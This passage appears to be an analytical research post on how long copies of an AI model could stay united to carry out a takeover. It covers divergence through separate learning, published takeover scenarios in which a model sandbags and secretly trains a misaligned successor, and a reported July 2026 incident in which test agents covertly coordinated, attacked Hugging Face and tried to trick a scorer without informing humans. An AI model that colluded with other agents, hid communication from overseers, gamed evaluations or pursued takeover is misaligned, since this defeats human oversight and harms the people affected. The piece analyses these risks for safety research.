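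Character training that pulls copies towards a shared centre would keep them together only if it sped up too. If the company kept giving each copy the same amount of training per day, the typical distance would level off at about 8.7 instead of 1.6, well beyond the limit. A training schedule that keeps copies united at human speed could fail at 30 times that speed unless the company bases it on how much the copies have learned.

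### How often do companies replace their models?

If a company replaces a copy and discards its memories, that copy's separate learning ends. Differences between copies then can't build up for longer than the time between replacements.

Those intervals are now short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later, and Opus 5 was available by late July 2026. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 in four months, with GPT-5.1 in between. Kokotajlo and colleagues revised their forecasts in April 2026, three months after publishing their model, and added data on Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A user who always switched to the newest major version would have changed models roughly every two to six months, though some customers keep an older version long after its successor is available.

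If a company replaces its AI copies every three months, each copy gets three months of separate experience at human speed, but seven and a half years at 30 times human speed. To keep that at three months, the company would have to replace its copies every three days, which is hard if each new model needs a long training run. If takeoff shortened the interval to one month, each copy would still get ten times as much experience before replacement as it does at human speed today.

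The training time added in the August forecast slows takeoff, which gives existing copies longer to work before their successors arrive. But it also means that a better algorithm improves the AI only through a newly trained model, and each new model is a chance to bring all copies back to one snapshot. If takeoff consists of many rapid model generations, copies could do very little separate learning in each one. Copies would not be reset this way if they improved mainly by learning on the job, or if a policy paused the training of new models but let existing ones keep working and learning.

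A company might also be reluctant to discard a copy's memories. After several years of work, the copy's notes on a customer or a research programme could be more valuable than the improvement in the new weights. If every successor received its predecessor's notes, replacing copies would do little to reduce divergence in memory, the kind that today's systems accumulate most readily.

### Differences between generations

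A new model may have quite different goals from the old one. If the company replaces every copy at once, all the copies share this change, so it creates no divergence. If the company replaces only half of them, the two groups' goals may be further apart than those of any two copies of the old model.

This could happen routinely, because companies often use a new model internally before they release it. Until the release, the internal and public copies come from different snapshots, even if every copy within each group is identical. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's internal AI was often at least a few months ahead of what the public could see. Lifland told AXRP that a closer race between companies would probably shrink that gap. A successor made by further training the old weights is more closely related to the old model than a larger network trained from scratch, because it shares the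 old model's pretraining.

An AI that wanted to keep its goals would have to pass them on each time it was replaced. In the scenario, a misaligned model called Agent-4 secretly trains its successor to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. It also holds back some of its research ability to gain time for this. Lifland was asked why Agent-4 should succeed at something people find so hard. He replied that it could put in perhaps 1,000 times as much quality-adjusted effort. He added that passing on a goal that training has already produced once may be easier than producing a new one, though he was pretty uncertain.

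The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that if Agent-4 wants power for itself and Agent-5 inherits that goal in the same form, Agent-5 will want power for Agent-5. In the scenario, Agent-4 instead gives Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, which avoids this problem.

If an AI failed to pass its goals on to the next generation, its plan might fail even if the copies within each generation agreed perfectly. Experiments that track how copies of a single model diverge would not detect this change in goals between generations.

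### Learning together or alone

Companies have a strong reason to pool what copies learn. In one month at human speed, 100,000 copies collect over 8,000 years of experience. At 30 times human speed, they collect 250,000 years in that month, while one copy learning alone collects 2.5. In work with colleagues, Kokotajlo suggests that learning from a whole fleet of deployed agents might make up for AI's need for so much data. If a fast takeoff depends on this kind of learning, the learning that drives it mostly changes all copies together.

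Pooling could also reduce drift itself. Suppose each copy's goals changed by an independent random amount, and the company averaged the changes and gave every copy the result. The average of $N$ such changes is smaller than a typical single change by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, or about 316 for 100,000 copies. Averaging would not reduce a change that all jobs pushed in the same direction. But training on pooled records isn't the same as averaging goals, and a few highly rewarded episodes might have far more influence than the rest.

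Between one pooled update and the next, copies still learn separately. Let $v$ be a copy's speed relative to a person, $\tau$ the time since it last shared a full snapshot with the others, and $q$ the share of its learning that never reaches them. If $q$ stays constant, its separate experience is

$x_{\text{sep}} = q\,v\,\tau$.

The table shows what this means at 30 times human speed. The 90% in the last column is an invented figure.

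| Time since the last full snapshot | Experience if copies learn alone | Separate experience if 90% reaches every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 6 days | 15 hours |
| 1 day | 1 month | 3 days |
| 1 month | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 3 months | 7.5 years | 9 months |
| 6 months | 15 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 60 years | 6 years |

Each copy could do anywhere from hours to decades of separate learning during a takeoff, and the takeoff's length alone explains only a small part of that range. Updating one shared model every five hours, as Cursor has done at times, would keep the copies' weights close together even during a long takeoff. If copies instead kept separate memories and were never replaced, each could accumulate a human lifetime of its own experience in two years.

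Copies cannot pool everything they learn. A law firm may forbid the company to use its files to train copies that work for its rivals, and lessons from a chemistry laboratory may be useless to a copy that negotiates contracts. Copies would probably pool most of what they learn within a customer or job and share less beyond it. Ten groups of 10,000 copies could then learn as ten separate systems. Copies within a group would remain almost identical, but the groups could diverge as fast as ten individual copies with different jobs, and each group would have 10,000 copies' worth of experience to learn from.

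## How long would copies have to act together to take over?

Separate learning can hinder a takeover only if it divides the copies before they have finished. A takeover can have three phases. The copies wait, doing their ordinary jobs without revealing what they want. They then take decisive action, and people either stop them or lose control. After that they hold power until people can no longer win it back. If $w$, $a$ and $h$ are the lengths of these phases, and $w$ runs from the common snapshot, the required duration is

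$R = w + a + h$.

The earlier example, with nine months of waiting and three of action, treated $h$ as zero. If people could still have reversed the result for another two years, the copies would have had to stay united for three years.

### What each phase asks of the copies

Waiting for a chance to take over requires little cooperation. The copies don't need to exchange messages or even have a plan, as long as each one keeps wanting the same outcome and behaves normally until the chance comes. But nearly all of them have to do this the whole time, since one copy that revealed its aims could alert people.

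An AI with long-term goals has good reasons to wait. A useful system tends to get more work and more access, which improves its position. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, cares much more about reliability than speed. It loses almost nothing by waiting a few years, compared with the long future it hopes to control, while acting too early could let people stop it for good.

Copies that couldn't pass on their goals would have to act before their company replaced them, often within a few months. If their successors did inherit the goals, the wait could last many generations, though each full replacement would reset $w$ to zero.

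Decisive action needs the closest cooperation, because copies in different places have to start together and adjust to one another while people respond. It is also probably the shortest phase, since people would start shutting down data centres once they noticed, and a slow attempt would give them time to finish. However, this only suggests that the copies would want to act quickly, and it doesn't give a value for $a$. An attempt that went badly could turn into a long conflict.

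Once the copies hold power, they no longer need secrecy, but keeping power requires physical work. Someone has to repair power stations, replace worn-out chips and mine the materials for new ones. Fast thinking only partly shortens this work, because factories still take time to build. The copies also have something to divide for the first time, so differences between them that had no practical effect while they waited could now start a conflict. People might be able to exploit such a conflict as long as they still do some of the essential work.

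### How long do published scenarios allow?

Several writers have made their arguments concrete with stories of how a takeover might go. The dates in these stories aren't forecasts of how long a takeover would take, but readers can check which assumptions make the takeover in each story short or long.

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, one of its two endings, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against its developers. Agent-4 has existed since September 2027. In November, the company starts using Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4. By December, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it makes itself indispensable to the government instead. According to the story, December is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Robots and factories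 multiply through 2028 and 2029, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

The takeover takes about four months from Agent-4's arrival if it is complete when people lose their last real chance to stop it, and about three years if it is complete only when the AI no longer needs people. No single set of copies has to stay united that long, because Agent-5 succeeds Agent-4 after two months, and in 2029 a jointly designed system called Consensus-1 replaces both Agent-5 and its Chinese rival. Agent-5's copies have to stay united the longest, for between one and two years.

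Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so it experiences about a century in the first half of 2028. *AI 2027* acknowledges in a footnote that institutions could rise and fall within the collective in that time, and that new ideologies could form and spread. In the scenario, the copies nevertheless remain a "near-perfect hive mind", mainly because a memory bank links all 400,000 of them. If 1% of what each copy learned never reached the others, then after six months each would have about a year of experience that the others lacked.

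The story also assumes that separate training doesn't divide the copies. Some groups of Agent-5 copies work on secure government computers and are specially trained to keep secrets, yet they find ways to pass useful ones to the rest. It also assumes that individual copies of Agent-4 don't care about being shut down, because shutdowns are routine and resisting them would disrupt the collective's work. A reader who doubts these assumptions could accept every date in the story and still expect the copies to split.

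Astral Codex Ten describes scenarios of a slower takeoff, based on a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. People hand more and more of the economy, and perhaps some of the military, to millions of AI assistants, because countries that refused would fall behind their rivals. At first the AIs don't risk a fight because people could do too much damage. That changes as the AIs gain wealth, numbers and better technology, and there may never be a moment when they rebel. Any conflict between AI and human factions would probably fall within a period of three or four years. In these scenarios, waiting, acting and holding power are all part of one long process, and copies that were never replaced would have to stay on the same side for most of it.

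These stories treat all copies of one company's model as a natural faction. Kokotajlo, who helped with them, suggested that if companies adapted a model mainly through instructions, its deepest values would probably come from its original training. If companies fine-tuned each copy differently, the AI that runs missile defence might have different values from the one that runs factories. The factions would then be smaller, and people might have more room to bargain. He wasn't very enthusiastic about promoting such differences to make AI safer, because the benefit depends on a long chain of assumptions.

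Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, asks whether AIs no cleverer than people could win through numbers. He supposes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, and that it takes $10^{30}$ calculations to train and $10^{14}$ per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run the system for

$\dfrac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years.

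That is enough computing power to run 300 million copies for a year each. A takeover could take longer than a year, because the same computing power could run 30 million copies for ten years, and the copies could earn money to rent more.

In Karnofsky's story, the copies mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow. They then gain control of places where people can't shut them down, build strength there, and act together around the world. He compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless isolated attacks and wait until they see a chance to win together. He gives no dates for these steps.

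The numbers are little guide to how fast the steps could go. A company couldn't find useful work for 300 million new workers overnight, and their inventions would still have to be built, tested and often officially approved. Governments would also compete to build their own systems, so copies of the first model might soon have to deal with AIs from other training runs. The practical delays would lengthen the copies' wait, but competition might push them to act sooner.

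Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. A single AI might then escape and copy itself. Those copies would come from a much more recent snapshot than copies that had spent years in different jobs, so they would have had less time to diverge before they acted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect little delay between AI becoming able to take over with a million copies and a million copies running. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. They also argue that AI could use human infrastructure for as long as it took to build something better. If so, AI would not have to delay a takeover to build its own infrastructure, but it could depend on human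 infrastructure for a long time afterwards.

| Scenario | Waiting | Decisive action | Holding power | What the timing depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | About 4 months, September to December 2027 | No single moment | About 2 to 3 years, until 2030 | Shared memory keeps the copies united; the robot economy doubles in under a year |
| Astral Codex Ten's stories | Part of a process of 3 or 4 years | Perhaps none | Part of the same process | People go on handing over power; each company's copies share values |
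| Karnofsky | No length given; starts around 2036 | No length given | No length given | Hundreds of millions of copies cooperate |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No length given; little delay in reaching large numbers | No length given | As long as AI needs human infrastructure | AI can use what people have built |

None of these accounts gives a duration for the decisive action. The largest uncertainty is about holding power, mostly because it is unclear how long AI would depend on human labour.

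### When could AI do without people?

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR proposed that AI counts as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. This requires very capable AI, as well as chips, power stations and mines, with robots to run and repair them. The AI must also already be deployed in these jobs, because if people still ran the power stations, even an AI capable of running them might not be able to build the necessary robots before the electricity failed.

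Cotra thinks AI might reach this point within five years, and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Part of the disagreement is about what today's humanoid robots lack. Cotra thinks their main weakness is more likely to be their brains than their bodies, in which case better AI could make existing designs much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades with the right inputs. Even a very clever robot wouldn't be worth using if it needed a factory repair every week.

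Lee also points to small delivery robots, which he wrote about six years before the debate, when they worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million to one billion cheap, easily repaired robots he thinks the job would need.

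Unwritten knowledge could delay a takeover further. Lee asked how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if all their workers disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it might take decades, because thousands of specialists know things such as which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable, and that a generally intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps partly biological ones. Lee expects that to take longer.

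The disagreement about bodies matters more for $h$ than the two headline dates do. If brains are the bottleneck, most of the machinery AI needed might already exist by the time it was clever enough to take over. Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt such systems within a couple of years of their becoming capable enough. But according to Cotra, Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years and still lacked the bodies. In that case, a takeover could become possible decades before AI could survive alone.

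Both forecasts count from the present. If AI systems took control in 2034 and became self-sufficient in 2036, they would depend on people for two years, not ten. If they took control after becoming self-sufficient, they wouldn't depend on people at all. A takeover might also change when they became self-sufficient. It could happen sooner if they put far more of the economy's resources into robots, or later if conflict destroyed the factories they needed.

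### AI that directs human workers

Cotra and Lee agree that a weaker form of independence would come much earlier. AI might do all the planning while people with cameras and earpieces followed its instructions. Lee thought this could be possible in principle a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he didn't think people would accept it.

Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers, but Lee thought they would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are spread around the world. If a machine in a Chilean mine can do 99% of the work, someone still has to be there to do the other 1%. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running, but nobody seems to have made a detailed count.

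Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, treats this arrangement as the first stage of very rapid industrial growth. AI advice could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes might increase physical output about tenfold. The gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work, but it could come fairly quickly because it wouldn't require new robots.

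It would, however, need people to cooperate, which gives the copies a reason to avoid open conflict while they hold power. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, workers move to the new industrial zones for very high pay, and the AI instructs them in every detail of building its factories.

### How fast could robots replace the workers?

In Forethought's next stage, robots do all the physical work, including building more robots. The world's robots most recently took six years to double in number. Forethought estimates that once robots can build more robots, their number would at first double in about a year.

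One of its calculations uses the value of factories and machines in American manufacturing, which is about twice what the industry produces in a year. If the industry made only factories and machines, it could double in about two years, and skilful control by AI might shorten that by a factor of two to four. The other calculation estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that cost \$100,000 and did \$240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. The cost of new factories would stretch this to between one and two years, but AI would also replace the paid human planning that goes into making a robot, which could bring it back to about one year.

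Growth would then speed up, because producers learn to make things more cheaply. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double each time the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and the growth rate doubles after every $k$ doublings, the total time can't exceed

$kT_0\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots\right) = 2kT_0$.

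If $T_0$ is one year, that is between two and ten years, however many robots are needed. In practice, growth would reach physical limits. In a last stage, very small machines might double in number in days or weeks, as fruit fly populations can, but Forethought doesn't expect doubling to get much faster than that.

Suppose there are 10,000 suitable robots and AI needs 100 million, the lower end of Lee's range. The number of robots must then double about 13 times, which takes 13 years at a constant one doubling a year. If the growth rate starts at that level but doubles after every five doublings, it takes about eight years. It takes about six years if the rate doubles after every three doublings, and about two if the rate doubles after each one.

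This calculation leaves out shortages of materials and the time needed to develop robots that can do every job, which Lee thinks is the longest step. But it suggests that once such robots exist, the rest of the change would probably take years rather than decades, somewhat less than Lee's 10 to 20 years.

One can check *AI 2027* against the same figures. Its factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If production then doubled once a year, they would make about 30 million more by the middle of 2030, far fewer than Lee's 100 million. *AI 2027* assumes faster growth, because the robot economy can buy supplies from the human one and the story's AI designs better machines than today's. Someone who shares Lee's doubts about robots would have to lengthen the period of holding power by many years.

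### Does a takeover require self-sufficiency?

AI would have to be self-sufficient to kill everyone and survive, but it might be able to gain irreversible control before that point. In the original post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical work.

The main objection is that people with essential jobs could refuse to do them, and if enough did, the data centres would eventually stop. But such a strike would be hard to organise, because the workers would have to realise that AI had taken control and then act together across many countries and trades. Shutting down the power stations would also cut off their own electricity. And in *AI 2027*, most people are well off and trust the AI, so they don't want to resist until it is too late.

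The number of essential workers also matters, because the copies would find it hard to watch or threaten tens of millions of people. Cotra points out that once AI needed only thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing helpers could be enough. People's ability to reverse a takeover would therefore probably fade well before AI became fully self-sufficient. Until then, the copies would have to avoid a serious split, because each side would need human workers and might offer people some power in return for their help.

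The table shows how much the required duration depends on the answer. In its invented timeline, the copies share a snapshot on 1 January 2031, wait nine months, and then act for three months. It also assumes that the takeover doesn't change the date of self-sufficiency.

| When people can no longer reverse the takeover | Holding power | Required duration |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the action ends | None | 1 year |
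| When AI becomes self-sufficient, in early 2036 (Cotra's ten years) | 4 years | 5 years |
| When AI becomes self-sufficient, around 2076 (Lee's median) | 44 years | 45 years |

Giving all the copies the same new version a month before the action would cut the first row to four months, but the last row would still be more than 44 years. Replacing the copies before a takeover can do little about a long period of holding power afterwards. The copies would need another way to keep acting together during that period, when no company would be sending them all the same new version.

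## How much divergence would stop copies acting together?

Copies can work together without wanting the same thing. People with different aims fight on the same side in wars, and a copy could join a takeover for its own reasons. How much divergence a group can tolerate depends on what each copy stands to gain and on how many copies the plan could lose and still succeed.

### When does a copy gain by joining?

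Let $p$ be the chance that a takeover succeeds. For a particular copy, let $v$ be the value of success, $f$ the value of failure and $h$ the value of not joining. (In the last section $h$ was a length of time, but here it is a value.) The copy gains by joining if

$pv + (1-p)f > h$.

With $p = 0.6$, $f = 0$ and $h = 0.3$, a copy joins whenever $v$ exceeds 0.5. If 1 stands for a world arranged exactly as the copy would like, it will help bring about a world only a little more than half as good by its own standards.

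The earlier examples assumed that copies could act together until their goals were 6 units apart. The formula also gives a limit of 6 units if $v$ falls evenly from 1 for a copy whose goals match the group's to 0 for a copy 12 units away. But changing anything else in the formula changes the limit.

| Situation | $v$ must exceed | Copies join if they are closer than |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.6$, $f = 0$, $h = 0.3$ | 0.50 | 6 units |
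| Success is more likely ($p = 0.9$) | 0.33 | 8 units |
| Success is less likely ($p = 0.3$) | 1.00 | No copy joins |
| Failure brings punishment ($f = -0.3$) | 0.70 | 3.6 units |
| Copies are better off as they are ($h = 0.5$) | 0.83 | 2 units |

A copy 5 units from the group would join in the first two situations and stay out in the others. People could therefore break up a coalition without changing any copy's goals, for example by treating the copies better.

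The copies' decisions also depend on one another, because $p$ falls when some of them stay out. If $p$ fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the limit would shrink from 6 units to 4.8. Copies at distances between 4.8 and 6 units would then leave, which would lower $p$ again. This feedback could quickly break up a coalition that looked secure, or quickly bring copies in after one early success.

However, a single copy among 100,000 hardly affects $p$. If it would benefit from the results whether or not it helped, it might do better to stay out and let the others take the risk. The condition fits best when copies that stay out get nothing, or when many similar copies in effect decide together. Copies that reason alike might see themselves as deciding together, since any reason one found for staying out would probably occur to the rest.

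### Could copies with different goals make a deal?

A group can raise $v$ for a reluctant copy by promising it part of what it wants. Two equally strong factions might agree to split whatever they gain. If a faction values every unit of resources equally, half is worth 0.5 to it, which isn't quite enough in the table's first situation. If the first units matter most, so that a share $x$ is worth $\sqrt{x}$, half is worth 0.71 and both factions join. With ten factions, each gets a tenth, worth 0.32, and none of them joins. Factions can do better than this if they want different things. For example, one that cares about life on Earth would hardly conflict with one that wants to do mathematics on computers in space.

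In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested that AI systems could go further and merge their goals. If two systems have goals that one can write as utility functions $U_1$ and $U_2$ (formulas that score each possible outcome), they could jointly build a new system that maximises

$U = wU_1 + (1-w)U_2$

and hand over everything they control to it. The weight $w$ would reflect how strong each side's bargaining position was. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* is a fictional example. Once such a system is in charge, there are no longer two parties who could fall out.

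Any deal of this kind relies on promises made before the takeover, and these may not bind anyone afterwards. While the factions need one another, each has a strong reason to promise fair shares. Once one of them controls the robots and factories, it may no longer need the others, and no court would enforce its promise. A faction that foresees this will discount the others' promises, which lowers $v$.

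Merging avoids the problem only if each side can check that the new system has the agreed goals and that the other side has withheld nothing. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights. Today's models also don't contain a utility function that someone could copy into a formula, and training a successor on material from two models won't necessarily average their goals. Copies might be better than people at checking one another because they share many internal concepts, but separate learning could erode this advantage along with their shared goals.

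Copies may also each favour themselves. If each of 100,000 copies wants as much computing power as possible for itself, an equal merger gives each a hundred-thousandth of the total, even though their goals are worded identically. If each only wants to keep running, one agreement could satisfy them all with few resources. So how much each copy wants can matter as much as how far its goals differ from those of other copies.

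### Majority or unanimity?

A copy that turns against the plan might stop helping, or it might tell people. How much this harms the plan depends on the phase of the takeover. Waiting in secret requires every copy to stay silent, while running power stations and factories after the takeover might require, say, 90% of them.

Suppose that each of 100,000 copies has a 0.1% chance per month of turning against the plan, independently of the rest. (The figure is invented, and a fifth of the rate in the earlier example of sudden changes.) About 100 copies will have turned after a month. A plan that needs 90% of them is in no danger, because it takes almost nine years for 10% to turn. But with $N$ copies that each turn at rate $r$, the average wait for the first one is

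$\dfrac{1}{Nr} = \dfrac{1}{100{,}000 \times 0.001} = 0.01$ months,

or about seven hours. The chance that no copy has turned after a full day is about 4%. To have a 95% chance of a whole year without a single departure, each copy's monthly chance of turning would have to be below about one in 23 million.

Changing two assumptions makes this result less extreme. First, copies that start out identical would probably turn very rarely in the beginning and more often as they diverged. If the monthly rate began at zero and rose by 0.1 percentage points each month, the first copy would still turn after only about four days on average. Second, and more important, many copies that turn may tell nobody, and people may not believe those that do. If only one in a thousand copies that turned led to the plan's exposure, the plan would stay secret for ten months on average.

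### What if copies turn together?

The seven-hour figure also assumes that copies turn independently. Copies with the same weights could have the same reasons to turn. They might all read the same news or receive the same update, and a doubt that one of them wrote into a shared memory could reach the others within minutes. If copies turned only because of shared causes like these, no copy would turn in most months, and all of them would turn in about one month in a thousand.

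The table compares several arrangements. In all of them, each copy has the same 0.1% chance of turning in a month.

| How copies turn | Average wait for the first departure | Chance that at least 10% turn within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | 7 hours | Practically none |
| Ten groups of 10,000, each group as one | 8 years | 11% |
| All together | 83 years | 1.2% |
| 99% of the risk shared, 1% separate | 1 month | 1.2% |

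When copies turn because of shared causes, secrecy is much easier to keep, but the group can also lose its majority all at once. Measuring only how often a single copy turns would not show whether a group would last seven hours or 83 years.

Even if 99% of the risk comes from causes that affect every copy, as in the last row, the remaining 1% produces about one lone departure a month among 100,000 copies. Such departures would come from experiences that only one copy had, like the single well-rated refund that changed the simulated customer-service agent. Separate learning adds more of these experiences, so it could break a conspiracy of silence while the average difference in goals was still small, and long before the group lost its majority.

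### How long do human conspiracies last?

The closest available data on large groups keeping secrets come from people. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to show that some popular conspiracy theories would need more silent participants than is plausible. He assumed that people leak independently and that any one leak is enough to expose the secret. If each of $N$ people has a chance $\ell$ of leaking in a year, the probability of exposure by time $t$ is

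$L = 1 - e^{-\phi t}, \qquad \phi = 1 - (1-\ell)^N$.

Grimes estimated $\ell$ from three scandals. The US National Security Agency's PRISM programme, which spied on internet users, involved at most 30,000 people and lasted six years before exposure. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, involved at most 6,700 people and lasted 25 years after it became unethical. Both give a leak rate of about 4 per million people per year. Faulty forensic work at the FBI, which involved about 500 people over six years, gives a rate about 60 times higher. Using the lowest of the three rates, Grimes calculated that a group could have at most 2,531 members to keep its risk of exposure at 5% or less for five years, and at most 1,257 to do so for ten years.

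At that rate, 100,000 people would keep a secret for about three years on average, which is long enough for some of the takeovers in published scenarios. But the formula is unreliable for groups this large. Grimes uses $\phi$ as the expected number of leaks per year, although it is the chance of at least one. The two are nearly equal in small groups, but a chance can't exceed 1, so under the formula even an infinite number of conspirators would keep the secret for a year on average. If leaks can happen at any moment, the expected number per year should be $N\ell$. For 100,000 people at the FBI rate, that is 24.5 leaks a year, with the first after about 15 days.

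Readers found a different error. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that Grimes had treated groups that shrink over time as if they had been at their final size all along. As members died, the chance that the secret had already come out appeared to fall, which nmrqip compared to dead patients springing back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with

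$L = 1 - e^{-\int_0^t \phi(s)\,ds}$,

which adds up the risk at each moment. The results for groups of constant size did not change. The corrected form suits AI copies better, since a company can start or delete thousands of them in a day, and deleting a copy does not take back what it has already told people.

The estimates of $\ell$ have drawn more criticism than the formula. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general rate from three such different cases, and Richard Tol thought three were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

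Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that Grimes could only study exposed conspiracies. If many others are still secret, his estimated rates are too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted everyone who worked at an institution, although far fewer people may have known the secret, which would make the rates too low. Nobody knows which error is larger.

Hagen's most useful objection is that one leak is often not enough. An AT&T technician and two National Security Agency employees revealed parts of the agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, but little happened until Snowden produced proof. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. A copy that warned people about a takeover might face the same problem, especially if its company had already seen models make false accusations. But the company could check the records of the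 accused copies, which is easier than investigating people.

Human leak rates can't replace the invented 0.1%, though. People in a conspiracy have different upbringings, friends and consciences, so treating their leaks as independent is fairly reasonable. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for copies of one model.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

There is now one large real case of AI agents joining an unauthorised action. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and meant each agent to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR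 and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board.

The agents joined in the same action although they did not all run on the same weights. About 95% were instances of a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. The investigators could not rule out a few instances of other models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also describes two models and attributes the intrusion mainly to the internal one.

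The agents acted together for days. The main message board began late on 8 July, and the investigators followed it until 13 July. In that time the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack was at full strength for less than a day. Hundreds of agents joined it on 11 July, and early the next morning many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

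Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. They had different tasks, but many were impossible, and the agents hoped to find out how an automatic scoring program worked so that they could trick it into giving them a pass. An AI model reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

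This fits the condition for joining quite well. An agent with an impossible task had almost nothing to lose by taking part, so its $h$ was close to zero. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the group. One of them had a very large budget left but concluded that its own prospects were already near zero. Another agent, however, dropped a planned experiment because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit.

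#### Did any agent object?

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part and another that limited what it would do. Separately, an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to data. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first obeyed.

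None of them told a human. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, or saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Others posted their concerns on the message board instead. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, about a week after the attack had peaked. So an agent can leave a group without exposing it. A forecast of how long copies could keep a secret would need the rate at which they inform people, which could be far below the rate at which they refuse to help.

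The nearly 500 agents that joined did not decide independently, because they were reading the same board and most of them had the same model's habits. According to OpenAI, the internal model's agents had also been trained when agents were already using an earlier unintended message board. One researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If training taught the model to help any agent it met, that habit might explain most of the participation.

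The agents also had trouble trusting one another. Names on the board were easy to fake, and on 13 July, after at least one case of accidental impersonation, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted keys, though one agent accepted a signature without checking it. Others quarrelled over shared equipment or ignored requests to wait. One said it would take a risky step unless someone objected, then waited about 40 seconds for a reply. These problems arose within five days among agents that wanted much the same thing, and factions trying to divide power would need far more reliable promises.

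#### What can a few days show?

In the incident, hundreds of agents found one another, divided up work and joined an action that nobody had planned when they started. They did this even though most of their transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so a good deal of separate activity need not prevent agents from cooperating.

But the 90% figure doesn't show how many of the tens of thousands of agents would have joined. Agents mostly found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so most of those who found it were already willing to break rules. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

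The incident shows that this kind of cooperation can last at least five days. It doesn't show how much longer the agents could have stayed united, because something outside the group stopped most of them. It also doesn't show whether copies that had spent a year in different jobs would still join in, since these agents all had the same kind of task and the same kind of reward.

The agents also wanted information about the scorer, which was unusually easy to share. It could help every agent, and passing it on took almost no effort, so they never had to decide who would get how much. After a takeover, by contrast, the copies would have land, factories and computing power to divide.

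Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot. A reader's comment on a copy of that post suggests that the cause may be simple: a system that tries very hard to complete its task may find it useful to communicate and hide information. Both views could be right, because agents could do serious harm together without any lasting wish for power. But their motive affects how long they would stay together. An agent that joins a group to get a passing score might leave if people offered it a pass for reporting the others. In July nobody could make that offer, because the people responsible didn't yet know there was a group.

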